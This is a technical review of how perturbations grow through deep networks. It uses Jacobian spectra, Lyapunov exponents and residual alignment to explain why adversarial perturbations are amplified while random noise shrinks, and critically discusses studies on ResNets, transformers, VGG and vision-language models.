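| Score, cross-entropy | 2.00 | 2.00 |

All three functions place the boundary in the same position, so a ridge in the probabilities of a network trained with cross-entropy can come entirely from the final step that turns scores into probabilities.

With three classes, even the gain of the probabilities does not always peak at the boundary. In a symmetric Gaussian example, the gain has a local minimum at the boundary near the point where all three classes meet, where the two leading classes each have a probability below about 0.379. Farther along the boundary, it has a local maximum instead. Both cases also occurred in a small trained network. The strongest direction still points straight across the boundary in both cases, so it can be a reliable guide to the boundary even where the gain is not.

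Storm and colleagues computed the Jacobian only up to the last hidden layer. The relation is even looser there, because a hidden layer can amplify changes that the output layer removes. Panahi and colleagues give an example in which the hidden layer's gain rises from 1.01 on the boundary to 2.04 at a distance of one from it, while the part that affects the score falls from 1 to 0.42. They also trained a small network on two interlocking crescents of points. With ordinary cross-entropy training, 19 per cent of 4,813 test points had a larger hidden-layer gain than the nearest point on the boundary. Adding a penalty reduced this to 0.12 per cent and barely changed accuracy.

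Other experiments find ridges. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) studied networks whose layers form a continuous flow, and the ridges coincided with the decision boundaries. Khromov and Singh also found the highest gain near the boundary in a network trained on three overlapping classes in a plane. That network fitted every training point, including any that lay in another class's region, so its boundary may have had to bend around single points. The theory of Panahi and colleagues assumes an ideal classifier, whose boundary would not bend around such points, so real networks may have ridges even where the theory predicts a constant gain.

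### Why the two findings are compatible

Each ResNet spectrum describes one unit, while the exponents describe the whole chain of units from the input, so small differences build up in them. If the gain in each of 54 units is 3 per cent higher for one image than for another, a change to the first image ends up 4.9 times as long as a change of the same size to the second. A 3 per cent difference would be hard to see on a plot of one unit's spectrum.

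Two images can give every layer the same singular values but give the whole network different ones. The network's singular values also depend on how the stretching and shrinking directions of successive layers line up, which can change from one image to another. Suppose two layers each have singular values 2 and 0.5. If the first layer sends its stretched direction into the direction the second layer stretches, the pair has singular values 4 and 0.25. If the first layer sends it into the direction the second layer shrinks, both singular values of the pair are 1.

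The summaries also differ. The ResNet plots show thousands of singular values per curve, while the exponent uses only the largest singular value. The skip connection holds most of the plotted values on a plateau at one for every image, so a plot of 16,384 values can look the same for five images even if their largest values differ a lot.

The architectures also differ greatly. Storm and colleagues used MNIST networks with 20 units per layer, no skip connections and a smooth activation function, and their results suggest that the variation shrinks with width. The ResNets have thousands of values per activation map. A sample of five images is also unlikely to include a rare one that lies close to a boundary.

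Khromov and Singh computed the largest singular value of a ResNet-18's input-output Jacobian for every training image in ImageNet. They then took the 1,000 images with the largest values and did the same for a million weighted averages of them. These mixtures had larger values than the ordinary images, but the distribution shifted by less than a factor of two. Over 18 layers, a factor of two changes the Lyapunov exponent by only 0.04.

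## Do the layers' spectra predict growth through the whole network?

Each layer's singular values only loosely limit how much a small change can grow through the network. If none is above one, the change cannot grow. If some are, its growth depends on whether successive layers stretch the same directions, which can't be determined from the singular values alone.

For a chain of n units with Jacobian J = Jₙ … J₂ J₁, the largest singular values obey

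s₁(J) ≤ s₁(Jₙ) × … × s₁(J₂) × s₁(J₁)

with equality only when the units' most stretched directions line up.

### How alignment changes the result

Two layers that each have singular values 2 and 0.5 can cancel or compound to a gain of 4. Applying diag(2, 0.5) and then diag(0.5, 2) gives the identity, while applying diag(2, 0.5) twice gives diag(4, 0.25).

Between the two extremes, the result depends on the angle between the direction that leaves the first layer stretched and the direction that the second layer stretches:

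| Angle | Largest singular value of the pair |
|---|---|
| 0° | 4.00 |
| 45° | 2.99 |
| 80° | 1.38 |
| 90° | 1.00 |

In two dimensions, most angles leave a good deal of growth, but real activation maps have thousands of dimensions, and unrelated directions there are nearly always close to perpendicular. In a first-stage map with 16,384 numbers, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 1/128, so they are within half a degree of a right angle. Unless something aligns each unit's strongest output direction with the next unit's strongest input direction, their largest gains should rarely compound.

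A residual unit's spectrum has a plateau at one, so the unit mostly passes on the directions it doesn't stretch. Suppose a stage has 18 units, as in ResNet-110, and each unit has one singular value of 1.1 and all the others at one. If all 18 units stretch the same direction, a change along it grows by a factor of 1.1¹⁸, or about 5.6. If each unit instead stretches a different direction, perpendicular to the others, the stage has 18 singular values of 1.1 and none larger.

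The product of the stage's singular values is 5.6 with or without alignment, because the determinants of square matrices multiply. Alignment concentrates the same total stretching in one direction. It also lowers the count of unstable directions from 18 to one, so by that count the aligned stage looks 18 times more stable, even though its worst-case growth is larger.

### The product of layer norms

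The simplest way to bound a network's sensitivity is to multiply the largest singular values of its layers. Szegedy and colleagues computed these values for AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier with five convolutional and three fully connected layers. For the convolutions they used a Fourier transform, which splits a convolution into one small matrix per spatial frequency. The largest singular value among these matrices is also the largest singular value of the whole convolution.

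| Layer | Upper bound on the gain |
|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 10 |
| Convolution 3 | 7 |
| Convolution 4 | 7.5 |
| Convolution 5 | 11 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 |

The eight numbers multiply to about 793,000, without the normalisation layers, which have their own bounds. This product guarantees little. The same paper found adversarial changes for AlexNet that averaged 0.0065 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives a total length of about 2.5 for an image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours. If the network reads its pixels on that scale, the bound allows such a change to alter the gap between two class scores by up to √2 × 793,000 × 2.5, or about 2.8 million, so it could rule out an attack of this size only for an image with a larger margin than that.

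The gap widens with depth. Khromov and Singh computed the product for ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, counting each residual block as one plus the bound of its branch. The product was already around 10²⁷ before training. It exceeded the largest singular value that the input-output Jacobian reached on any of 200,000 training images by up to about 40 orders of magnitude. A factor of about 6.3 per layer, which would not look alarming in any one layer, is enough to produce that difference over 50 layers.

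Besides leaving out the ReLUs, the product assumes perfect alignment from layer to layer and branches that always reinforce their skip connections.

Part of the gap could also arise because the measured value is too low, since the network may be more sensitive at untested inputs. To check this, Khromov and Singh built a case small enough to search thoroughly, using the network from the previous section that fitted three overlapping classes in a plane. It has two hidden layers of 100 units and was trained on 45 points.

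| Estimate of the largest gain | Value |
|---|---|
| Largest singular value at the 45 training points | 135.8 |
| Largest singular value over a million points covering the region | 144.2 |
| Product of layer norms | 389.1 |

A search over a region twice as wide gave the same value, 144.2. Searching only the training points gave 94 per cent of that value. The product was 2.7 times too large, even though the network has only three weight matrices.

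Such a search is impossible in larger networks, but the partial checks gave similar results. For six convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, measuring at adversarially altered images instead of the originals changed the largest value by between −6 and +4 per cent. Mixtures of the most sensitive ImageNet images raised the values for a ResNet-18 by less than a factor of two, as the previous section described. The gain could still be much larger at inputs far from any image, but a classifier's stability on photographs doesn't depend on those inputs.

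A loose bound could still be useful if it rose and fell with the measured value. It doesn't do so reliably:

- **Width.** In the fully connected networks whose measured value grew 63-fold during training at a width of 256 and 40-fold at 65,536, the bound grew 66-fold and 10-fold.
- **Training time.** By the trends that Khromov and Singh fitted to ResNet-50, the bound grew about 19-fold between epochs 60 and 90, and the measured value by a factor of about 1.2.
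- **Depth.** In small trained networks, doubling the depth multiplied the bound by about 10 and the measured value by about 4, again by their fitted trends. In the same networks before training, doubling the depth raised the bound by about 23 per cent while the measured value fell by more than 80 per cent.

Layer norms are most clearly misleading for untrained networks. They predict that deeper networks are slightly more sensitive than shallower ones, but the deeper networks are far less sensitive.

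### The spectra of whole stages

Computing the Jacobian of a whole stage avoids the bound, and Rothauge and colleagues did this for the three stages of ResNet-56 and ResNet-110. Unlike the spectra of the units inside them, the stage spectra have no plateau at one, and each has a few very large singular values. As with the units, the curves for five test images nearly coincide, and so do those for the two networks. Rothauge and colleagues leave open how the stage spectra follow from the unit spectra.

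The disappearance of the plateau has a simple possible explanation. A single unit has at least m − 2r singular values of exactly one, where m is the number of active outputs and r is the rank of its branch Jacobian. Extending the proof to a chain of n units that keep the size of the map gives at least

p − 2( r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ )

where p is the number of outputs that stay on after every unit. Each unit adds a term of rank at most rᵢ to what the chain has done so far, and these ranks add up. The invented unit from earlier, with 2,000 active outputs and a branch of rank 500, has a guaranteed plateau of 1,000 values. Two such units in a row, with the same outputs on, have a guaranteed plateau of zero.

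Weak branches lead to the same outcome for a different reason. If a direction's gain is between 0.99 and 1.01 in every unit, its total gain over 18 units can be anywhere from 0.83 to 1.20, so a plateau in each unit's spectrum can become a slope in the stage's spectrum. The first stage is more informative than the second and third, which start with a resizing unit whose spectrum has no plateau.

Summing the ranks assumes that each branch acts on new directions. Ignoring the ReLUs, if all the branches read from and wrote to the same 500 dimensions, the total rank would stay at 500 however many units there were, and the plateau would remain. The first stage has no plateau, which suggests that different branches change different directions, or that many weak changes add up.

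The very large values, however, suggest that some gains do compound. If they do, an average gain of only 1.29 over 18 units would produce a stage value of 100. A single strong unit could also produce a value that large, and the published unit spectra cover only the first and fifth units of each stage, so they can't rule one out elsewhere. Determining whether gains compound would require comparing the singular vectors of different units.

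### Residual Alignment

Li and Papyan made that comparison for the branches and found a pattern they call Residual Alignment. For each block j, they took the 30 strongest left and right singular vectors of the branch Jacobian, as the columns of matrices Uⱼ and Vⱼ. Then they applied these to the branch Jacobian Bᵢ of every other block:

Uⱼᵀ Bᵢ Vⱼ

If blocks i and j have the same top singular vectors, this 30 × 30 matrix is diagonal, with the singular values of Bᵢ along the diagonal. If their vectors are unrelated, the entries show no such pattern.

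They trained five designs on five data sets: MNIST, FashionMNIST (small images of clothing), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes.

| Design | Blocks | Layers in each branch |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 16 | Two of width 512 |
| Convolutional, one map size | 16 | Two with 64 channels on 16 × 16 maps |
| Convolutional, two map sizes | 16 | As above, then 128 channels on 8 × 8 maps from the ninth block |
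| Short fully connected, with and without skip connections | 8 | Two of width 512 |
| Short convolutional, with and without skip connections | 8 | Two with 64 channels on 16 × 16 maps |

In a network of the third design trained on CIFAR-100, nearly every pair of blocks with the same map size gave a clear diagonal for one randomly chosen image. The alignment spanned more dimensions when the data had more classes. It was also stronger with stochastic depth, which randomly skipped 30 per cent of the blocks at each training step.

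Without skip connections, the diagonal appeared only when a block was compared with itself, where it appears by definition. The control used eight blocks because the 16-block network failed to train without skip connections.

This control doesn't show that gains fail to compound in plain networks. They compound if one layer's most amplified output lies along the direction that the next layer amplifies most. This doesn't require the two layers to share singular vectors, which is what the test above looks for. Li and Papyan cite a proof by Mulayoff and Michaeli that the flattest solutions of deep linear networks have this alignment between layers, and that their largest gain grows exponentially with depth.

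### Linear growth and exponential growth

In a network with skip connections, if every branch stretches the same direction and its output points the same way, a change along that direction grows by a factor of (1 + sᵢ) in block i, where sᵢ is the branch's top singular value. The total growth is the product of these factors, so it depends on how the sᵢ change with depth.

In the fully connected network, sᵢ fell off as 1/i after the first few blocks, as described earlier. If this rule held from the first block, the product would collapse:

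2/1 × 3/2 × 4/3 × … × 16/15 = 16

After k blocks the change is k + 1 times its original length, so it grows by the same amount in each block. Li and Papyan prove that the activations themselves then move in equal steps along a straight line, and they found such lines in their trained networks. The proof covers two classes and residual units without a final ReLU, and it assumes that a branch's output equals its Jacobian times its input. In a ReLU network, this assumption holds only if the branch adds no constants.

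The same 15 blocks give very different results under other assumptions:

| Top singular values of the 15 branches | Directions | Largest growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1/i | Shared | 16 |
| 1/i | All perpendicular | 2 |
| 0.5 in every block | Shared | 438 |

The first two rows have identical unit spectra, but their growth differs by a factor of eight. The third row shows how large exponential growth can get, but its contrast with the first row depends heavily on the choice of 0.5. A constant of 0.22 has the same sum over 15 blocks as the 1/i rule and gives a growth of 20, close to the rule's 16. The 1/i rule makes a large difference only in deeper networks, because it weakens each additional block.

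It also holds only for training images. In a footnote, Li and Papyan report that the growth becomes exponential when they compute the Jacobians on the boundary between classes, where the scores are close to zero. Their theory gives a reason. They treat the branch Jacobians as free matrices and choose them to separate two classes at a point on the boundary, with a penalty on the sum of their squared entries. An optimum exists in which all the branches share one direction and have the same top singular value. The argument runs as follows:

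1. For given singular values, sharing directions gives the largest difference between the class scores, and the penalty stays the same.
2. Singular values outside the shared direction add to the penalty without helping, so they can be zero.
3. For a given sum of the remaining values, equal ones give the largest product and the smallest penalty. Two blocks with values 0.5 and 0.5 give a growth of 2.25 and a penalty of 0.5, while 1 and 0 give a growth of 2 and a penalty of 1.

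Real training penalises the weights rather than the Jacobians, so this models the boundary behaviour but does not derive it for actual ResNets. But it agrees with Storm and colleagues' finding that Lyapunov exponents were largest near the boundary in their small networks.

It is uncertain how far Residual Alignment extends to ordinary classifiers. Li and Papyan's convolutional networks had a thousand times the weight decay of Khromov and Singh's ResNet-50 networks, and heavy weight decay strengthens the effect, as noted earlier. Li and Papyan say the alignment occurs in models that generalise well, but their own models' test accuracies on CIFAR-100 were 30.4 per cent for the fully connected design and 54.6 and 62.6 per cent for the convolutional ones. On ImageNette they were between 42.6 and 67.9 per cent.

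The stage spectra of the 2019 ResNets only partly fit the pattern. A few directions shared by the residual branches would explain the few very large singular values. But if the branches did little outside those directions, the first stage's spectrum should have kept a plateau, and it did not.

### Noise injected into a trained transformer

An experiment on an image transformer measured the growth from each layer to the output without computing any spectrum. Cha, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Later Is Better*, studied DeiT-S, a transformer with 12 layers that reads an image as 196 patch tokens and one class token, from which it predicts the class. They wanted to know at which depth it does least harm to discard tokens to save computation. Part of their answer was a noise test:

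1. After a chosen layer, add to each patch token a random vector one tenth as long as the token, and leave the class token alone.
2. Run the remaining layers and record the final class token z′. Without the noise it would have been z.
3. Compute ( ‖z′ − z‖ / ‖z‖ ) / 0.1 and average over 1,024 images and five draws of noise.

The result is a relative gain, as defined earlier, from the patch tokens to the final class token. They ran the test on clean images and on four kinds of severely corrupted ones:

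| Images | Noise after layers 1 to 4 | Noise after layers 9 to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Defocus blur | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| Fog | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| JPEG compression | 0.77 | 0.23 |

Noise at an early layer changes the output more than noise at a late layer, and the difference is larger on corrupted images. Cha and colleagues call this amplification, but every average in the table is below one, so the noise shrinks in relative terms as it passes through the network. On clean images, for example, a 10 per cent change to the patch tokens in the early layers becomes a 6 per cent change to the final class token.

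They explain the trend with the product of the remaining layers' Jacobians. Noise added earlier passes through more factors, so its gain is larger if those layers on average don't shrink changes. But part of the trend comes from the design of the test. Noise added to the patch tokens after layer 12 can't reach the class token, so its gain is zero. Leaving that layer out would raise the late average for clean images from 0.25 to about 0.33. More generally, noise added later has fewer layers left in which to spread from the patch tokens to the class token, whether or not those layers amplify it.

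They explain the results for corrupted images by suggesting that every remaining layer becomes slightly more sensitive and that this compounds. An increase of about 4.6 per cent per layer would be enough to raise the early figures from 0.60 to 0.92 over nine or ten layers. But the same increase should also raise the late figures by around 7 per cent, and the late figures fell by 8 to 32 per cent. The extra sensitivity must therefore lie mainly in the early and middle layers, or depend on the direction of the change.

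The noise test is also a weak check on the worst case. The patch tokens hold 75,264 numbers, so random noise has on average 1/75,264 of its squared length along any one direction. A single direction with a relative gain of 100 would add only 0.13 to the mean squared gain.

Discarding tokens is a less random disturbance than adding noise, and its effect depended much more on depth. Cha and colleagues removed 16 tokens at one layer at a time, using five different methods, and measured how much the class scores changed. On images with Gaussian noise, removal in the first four layers changed the scores 11 to 38 times as much as removal in the last four, depending on the method. The ratio for random noise in the tokens was 4.6. Sensitivity to random changes accounts for only part of the damage from removing tokens, and the rest presumably comes from the size and direction of the changes that removal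 makes at each depth.

### Growth rates at infinite depth

For infinitely deep chains of random layers, a theorem by Furstenberg and Kifer states exactly how single-layer gains combine. Borkar (2026), in *Exploding and Vanishing Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, applies it to residual connections. The theorem follows the direction u of a change from layer to layer. With random layers, the direction wanders, and in the long run it settles into a stable distribution over directions. The growth rate per layer is then

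average of log ‖A u‖

over the random layer Jacobians A and over that distribution of directions. Some chains have several stable distributions, each with its own growth rate, and these rates are the Lyapunov exponents. A layer's strong direction therefore matters only to the extent that changes arrive pointing along it, which is the role that alignment plays in a finite network.

Borkar makes four assumptions:

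- Each layer is a smooth function with as many outputs as inputs. This excludes ReLUs.
- The layers' parameters are independent random draws from one distribution.
- The Jacobians are invertible, and the logarithms of their largest gains, and of their inverses' largest gains, do not average to infinity. This excludes singular values of zero.
- As depth increases, the activations converge to a fixed point, at which the calculation then takes every Jacobian.

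The ResNets in the earlier sections violate most of these assumptions, since they have ReLUs, thousands of singular values at zero and units that change the size of the feature map. Layers that follow the 1/i rule also differ systematically with depth, so they are not draws from one distribution. Borkar calls the model stylised and offers it as a plausible mechanism.

The main claim is that adding a residual connection, which replaces A by I + A, brings the exponents closer to zero, their value for the identity matrix. As stated, this cannot be right in general. For example, A = 0.9 I satisfies the assumptions and has exponent log 0.9, or −0.11, but with the residual connection the exponent is log 1.9, or 0.64, which is farther from zero. The last step of the proof fails in this example because it requires I + A to produce less growth than A. The proof also keeps the distribution of directions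 fixed, although replacing A by I + A generally changes it.

For layers of the form aI with a > 0, the claim holds only when a is below about 0.62. With a = 0.1, for example, the exponent moves from −2.30 to 0.10. This agrees with the unit spectra, in which units with weak branches have nearly all their nonzero singular values close to one.

Even a correct exponent can fail to reflect growth that matters in a network of ordinary depth. Under the 1/i rule with shared directions, a change is 16 times as long after 15 blocks, and its average logarithmic growth is 0.18 per block. After 1,000 blocks it is 1,001 times as long, but the average has fallen to 0.007. The exponent is the limit of this average at infinite depth, which is zero, the same as for a network that leaves every change at its original length.

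## Why do adversarial perturbations grow when random ones shrink?

Two perturbations of the same length can have very different lengths after 54 residual units, because each unit's gain depends on the perturbation's direction. Rothauge and colleagues measured this in ResNet-110 with ten CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they compared random noise with an FGSM perturbation of the same magnitude that turned a correct classification into a wrong one. After every unit, they recorded the length of the difference between the clean and perturbed activation maps.

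| | Random noise | FGSM perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Stages 1 and 2 | Mostly grows | Mostly grows, and faster |
| Stage 3 | Shrinks | Jumps near the end |

Each length was divided by the size of the activation map, which halves from one stage to the next. If the divisor was the number of entries, a change that kept the same length from the first stage to the second would appear to double. The divisor is constant within a stage, so it can't have produced the jump within the third stage.

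Part of the contrast comes from how the perturbations were chosen. An FGSM perturbation that changes the predicted class must alter the scores by at least the margin, so it can't shrink to nothing, while random noise need not change them at all. But this doesn't explain why so much of the growth occurs in the last few units.

### The jump comes where the count is low

Adversarial perturbations grow most in the last units, even though the number of singular values above 1.01 falls slightly through the third stage. By that count, these units should be among the most stable in the network.

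To find out why, Rothauge and colleagues split the change entering each third-stage unit into its components aᵢ along the unit's right singular vectors. They then predicted the length of the change leaving the unit as √(a₁²s₁² + a₂²s₂² + …), where the sᵢ are the unit's singular values. The predicted length was close to the measured one. Each prediction started from the actual change entering that unit, so errors could not build up from one unit to the next.

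They plotted the components for units 12, 14, 16 and 18. Those along the strongest singular vectors were substantially larger in the later units, and in unit 18, the last, the change lay much closer to the top singular vector than elsewhere in the network. They report that random perturbations did not line up this way, but they did not publish the plots for them. (One caption calls the plotted perturbations random, but the text describes them as adversarial, and the caption itself goes on to explain the sudden increase, which only the adversarial ones showed.)

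The number of singular values above one can be misleading, as two hypothetical units show. Each has 4,096 singular values, like a regular third-stage unit. Unit A has 3,000 values of 1.05 and 1,096 of one. Unit B has one value of 10, 1,000 values of one and 3,095 zeros.

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of values above one | 3,000 | 1 |
| Gain for random noise | 1.04 | 0.52 |
| Gain for a change with a cosine of 0.3 to a top singular vector | 1.04 | 3.04 |

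In the last row, the rest of the change is spread evenly over the other directions. Unit B halves the noise and triples the aligned change. The late units of ResNet-110 similarly shrank noise and stretched aligned changes.

In 4,096 dimensions, random noise has on average 1/4,096 of its squared length, or 0.024 per cent, along any one singular vector, a cosine of about 0.016. Unit B's singular value of 10 therefore barely affects noise, whose gain would be 0.49 without it. The aligned change has a cosine of 0.3 with the singular vector for that value. The angle between them is still 73 degrees, but 9 per cent of the change's squared length lies along the vector, about 370 times as much as for noise.

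For the last unit of ResNet-110, this share is only a guide, because 53 units have already acted on the noise.

Noise probably shrinks in the third stage because the number of zero singular values grows. When a final ReLU is off, it removes the perturbation at that output. If the same output is off in the next unit, there is nothing left to remove. For the noise to keep shrinking, new outputs must switch off from unit to unit, or the residual branches must cancel part of what the skip connection carries. The steady fall in rank through the stage fits the first explanation.

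### Why an attack does not fade

For a linearised classifier, the smallest adversarial perturbation, in Euclidean length, that moves an image across the boundary between two classes points along the difference between two rows of the input-output Jacobian. It therefore lies in the space that the rows span, as *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) proves. On CIFAR-10, that space has at most ten of the input's 3,072 dimensions. Random noise has on average 0.33 per cent of its squared length there, so it would have to be about 17 times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation to have an equally large component in that space.

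FGSM uses only the sign of each entry in the loss gradient, which moves the perturbation partly out of that space. If the entries follow a bell curve, the cosine between the gradient and its signs is √(2/π), or about 0.80. The typical cosine between the gradient and random noise is 1/√3,072, or 0.018, which is 44 times smaller.

Linearisation preserves this advantage at every depth. Let dₖ be the change after unit k and gₖ the gradient of the loss with respect to that unit's output. The change moves forward through the Jacobian, and the gradient moves backward through its transpose:

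dₖ = Jₖ dₖ₋₁   and   gₖ₋₁ = Jₖᵀ gₖ

It follows that

gₖ · dₖ = gₖ · Jₖ dₖ₋₁ = Jₖᵀ gₖ · dₖ₋₁ = gₖ₋₁ · dₖ₋₁

The dot product of the change and the gradient is the same after every unit, and it equals the first-order rise in the loss. Since a dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths,

‖dₖ‖ ≥ ( rise in loss ) / ‖gₖ‖

An attack that raises the loss therefore has a minimum length at every depth. The same inequality applies to noise, but the minimum is typically 44 times lower, so noise can shrink.

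This derivation also suggests a cause for the late jump. The change has to be longer where the gradient is shorter, so the adversarial change would grow over the last units if the gradient shortened there. Rothauge and colleagues did not report gradient lengths, but a single backward pass per image would give them for all 54 units. The argument requires the perturbation to be small enough for linearisation to hold through the whole network, a stronger assumption than the one their unit-by-unit predictions tested.

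### Amplification in other networks

Two years before the ResNet-110 experiment, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, described the same contrast in a different network. They wanted to clean adversarial images before a classifier saw them. Their classifier was Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They trained one denoiser, a U-net, to bring the pixels of an attacked image as close as possible to the original, and compared it with a simpler autoencoder. The results below are for attacks that could change each pixel by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255:

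| Denoiser | Remaining pixel error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0437 | 14.4% |
| Autoencoder | 0.0360 | 36.7% |
| U-net | 0.0164 | 13.8% |

The U-net removed 62 per cent of the pixel error without improving accuracy. Accuracy was much higher with the autoencoder, which left more than twice as much error. To see why, Liao and colleagues attacked 30 images, taking four gradient steps against three networks at once, and measured the relative change in the activations at each layer. The perturbation left by the U-net grew from layer to layer. At the top layer, it was far larger than the change from Gaussian noise and close to the change from the original attack. Liao and colleagues called this the error amplification effect.

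They then trained the same U-net to match the classifier's scores on the clean image instead of its pixels. Accuracy rose to 69.2 per cent, and the change at the final layer fell almost to the level caused by random noise. But this denoiser's images were further from the originals in pixel distance than the attacked images were. It had added its own changes in directions that did little harm or counteracted the attack. This is strong evidence, from a different architecture and a multi-step attack, that direction matters more than size. The experiment didn't measure singular values, so it can't show which directions were responsible.

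Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, found that amplification can make a network less robust to attack when its activations are rounded to a few bits to save computation, even though rounding ought to erase small perturbations. In a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, rounding to five bits barely changed accuracy on clean images (94.7 against 94.8 per cent), but it lowered accuracy under an FGSM attack with a cap of 8 out of 255 from 39.3 to 30.2 per cent.

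They traced the loss to a threshold in attack strength. After the first convolutional layer, rounding to three bits reduced the relative change from attacks with a cap below about 3 and increased it for stronger ones. A small change usually stays within one rounding step and disappears, but a larger one pushes values into the next step, and rounding enlarges it. In VGG-16, a plain convolutional network, the relative change grew with depth, and it grew more with fewer bits. An attack that is small enough for rounding to erase at first can therefore become too large to erase a few layers later.

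Lin and colleagues attribute the growth to layers with Lipschitz constants above one. But random noise shrinks as it passes through the same layers, so adversarial perturbations must also align with the directions those layers amplify most. Lin and colleagues measured the growth layer by layer without a random baseline, so their results show that adversarial perturbations grow, but not how much of that growth is specific to them.

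### One direction for many images

If alignment with strong singular vectors makes a perturbation effective, an attacker should be able to start from those vectors and ignore the loss. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that a single small perturbation can make a classifier get most natural images wrong. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, applied the singular-vector approach to the harder problem of finding such a perturbation, using the Jacobian from the image to a hidden layer.

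They used a generalised singular vector, which gives the largest output change in one measure of size for a given input size in another. The input measure was the largest change to any pixel, and the output measure was the 10-norm, which depends mostly on the largest entries. Their method is power iteration with two changes:

1. It stacks the Jacobians of 64 images on top of one another, so that one input direction has to work for all of them.
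2. After each multiplication by the stacked matrix, it raises the size of each entry to the ninth power, keeping its sign. After each multiplication by the transpose, it keeps only the sign of each entry.

Like ordinary power iteration, the method avoids storing the Jacobian, which for an early layer of VGG-19 would take about 30 TB. FGSM is the special case with one image and the loss in place of the layer. The Jacobian then has a single row, and the best direction under a cap on each pixel is the sign of that row.

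They capped the change at 10 out of 255 and tested the perturbations on 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted class changed. These are some of the layers they tried:

| Network and layer | Generalised singular value | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, second pooling layer | 1,166 | 52% |
| VGG-16, block 3, first convolution | 2,200 | 39% |
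| VGG-16, block 3, third convolution | 6,283 | 50% |
| VGG-19, second pooling layer | 785 | 60% |
| VGG-19, block 3, third convolution | 3,064 | 52% |
| ResNet-50, first convolution | 59.7 | 44% |
| ResNet-50, a layer in the last stage | 138.8 | 34% |

For the VGG-19 pooling layer, 16 images were enough to reach a fooling rate of 56 per cent. The perturbations also transferred between networks. The one from VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 on 60 per cent of images and ResNet-50 on 47 per cent, which was more than ResNet-50's own perturbation did.

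The universal perturbations suggest that different images share at least some strong singular vectors in early layers. Nearly identical spectra, as in the ResNets of Rothauge and colleagues, would not imply this. Khrulkov and Oseledets explain the sharing by noting that their perturbations look like edge patterns and that classifiers of every design seem to learn edge detectors in their first layers. They do not report a fooling rate for random noise with the same cap, which would show how much of the effect comes from the perturbation's direction.

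The singular value predicted the fooling rate poorly. In VGG-16, the layer with the largest value in the table gave a slightly lower rate than the layer with the smallest. This is not surprising, since layers differ in their units and number of entries, and relative gain would be a fairer comparison. Khrulkov and Oseledets see a rough correspondence between networks, saying that VGG-19 has the largest values and the highest fooling rate. However, in all four layers for which they list both VGG networks, VGG-16 has the larger value.

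### Perturbations that move towards weak directions

A study of vision-language models, which take an image and a question and return a text answer, seems to suggest the opposite. In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3 on 100 ImageNet images. They took the singular vectors of weight matrices in the models and measured the share of each token's squared length along the ten strongest and the ten weakest input directions.

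An existing attack that does not use singular vectors raised the share along the weakest directions in two of the fully connected layers, while the share along the strongest directions stayed the same or fell. The attention layers did not show this trend.

They then built an attack that pushes tokens towards the weakest directions and compared it with six others, capping the change to each pixel at 0.002 to 0.005, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1. Compared with the strongest of the six, it reduced the overlap in wording between the model's descriptions of the clean and attacked images by a further 30 to 98 per cent on Qwen2.5-VL, and by up to 19 per cent on LLaVA-1.5 and 3 per cent on Gemma 3. On Qwen2.5-VL, pushing tokens towards the strongest directions instead did little damage.

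These results are compatible with the ResNet findings because Ramanaik and colleagues measured the direction of the attacked token, while Rothauge and colleagues measured the direction of the change. Suppose a weight matrix multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.01, and an attack moves a token from (1, 1) to (0, 1). The weak direction's share of the token's squared length rises from 50 to 100 per cent, but the change, (−1, 0), lies entirely along the strong direction, and the matrix makes it 10 times longer. So an attack can remove the part of a token that a layer would have passed on by making a change that the layer amplifies. Measuring the change in each token as well as the token itself would show whether this happens in the three models.

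Their explanation for the differences between models is weaker. They attribute the large effect on Qwen2.5-VL to it having the highest proportion of matrices with a singular value near zero, but in their own counts LLaVA-1.5 has a higher proportion at every threshold. For values below 0.001, for example, the proportion is 27.7 per cent for LLaVA-1.5 and 24.9 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL.

### Is the late jump a trait of the network or of FGSM?

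Rothauge and colleagues left open how much the jump depends on the attack method. FGSM takes a single step, while stronger attacks take many and recompute the gradient at each one. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, showed that this repetition matters for alignment. Each step of such an attack runs the perturbed image forward, compares its scores with the clean ones, and sends the difference backward. If the attack maximises the distance between the two sets of scores, the Jacobian stays constant and the step size is very large, repeating this step is exactly power iteration on the input-output Jacobian, and the perturbation turns towards the top singular vector. A single step is only one round, which generally gives a rough approximation of that vector.

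One experiment tested this alignment on a seven-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. For 200 test images, it compared perturbations from a ten-step attack with the singular vectors of the Jacobian from the image to the last hidden layer. The perturbations aligned strongly with the top singular vectors and progressively less with lower ones. A random network did not show this pattern. The alignment is therefore not peculiar to FGSM. But this Jacobian covers almost the whole network at once, so the experiment does not show at what depth the growth occurs.

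*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) conjectures that attacks with many small steps concentrate on the pixels to which the scores are most sensitive, while one-shot sign attacks do the opposite. The claim about sign attacks is plausible for FGSM, which changes a pixel that hardly matters by as much as one that matters a lot. The evidence so far is a pilot on VGG networks, in which a correlation had the predicted sign for all three attacks tested.

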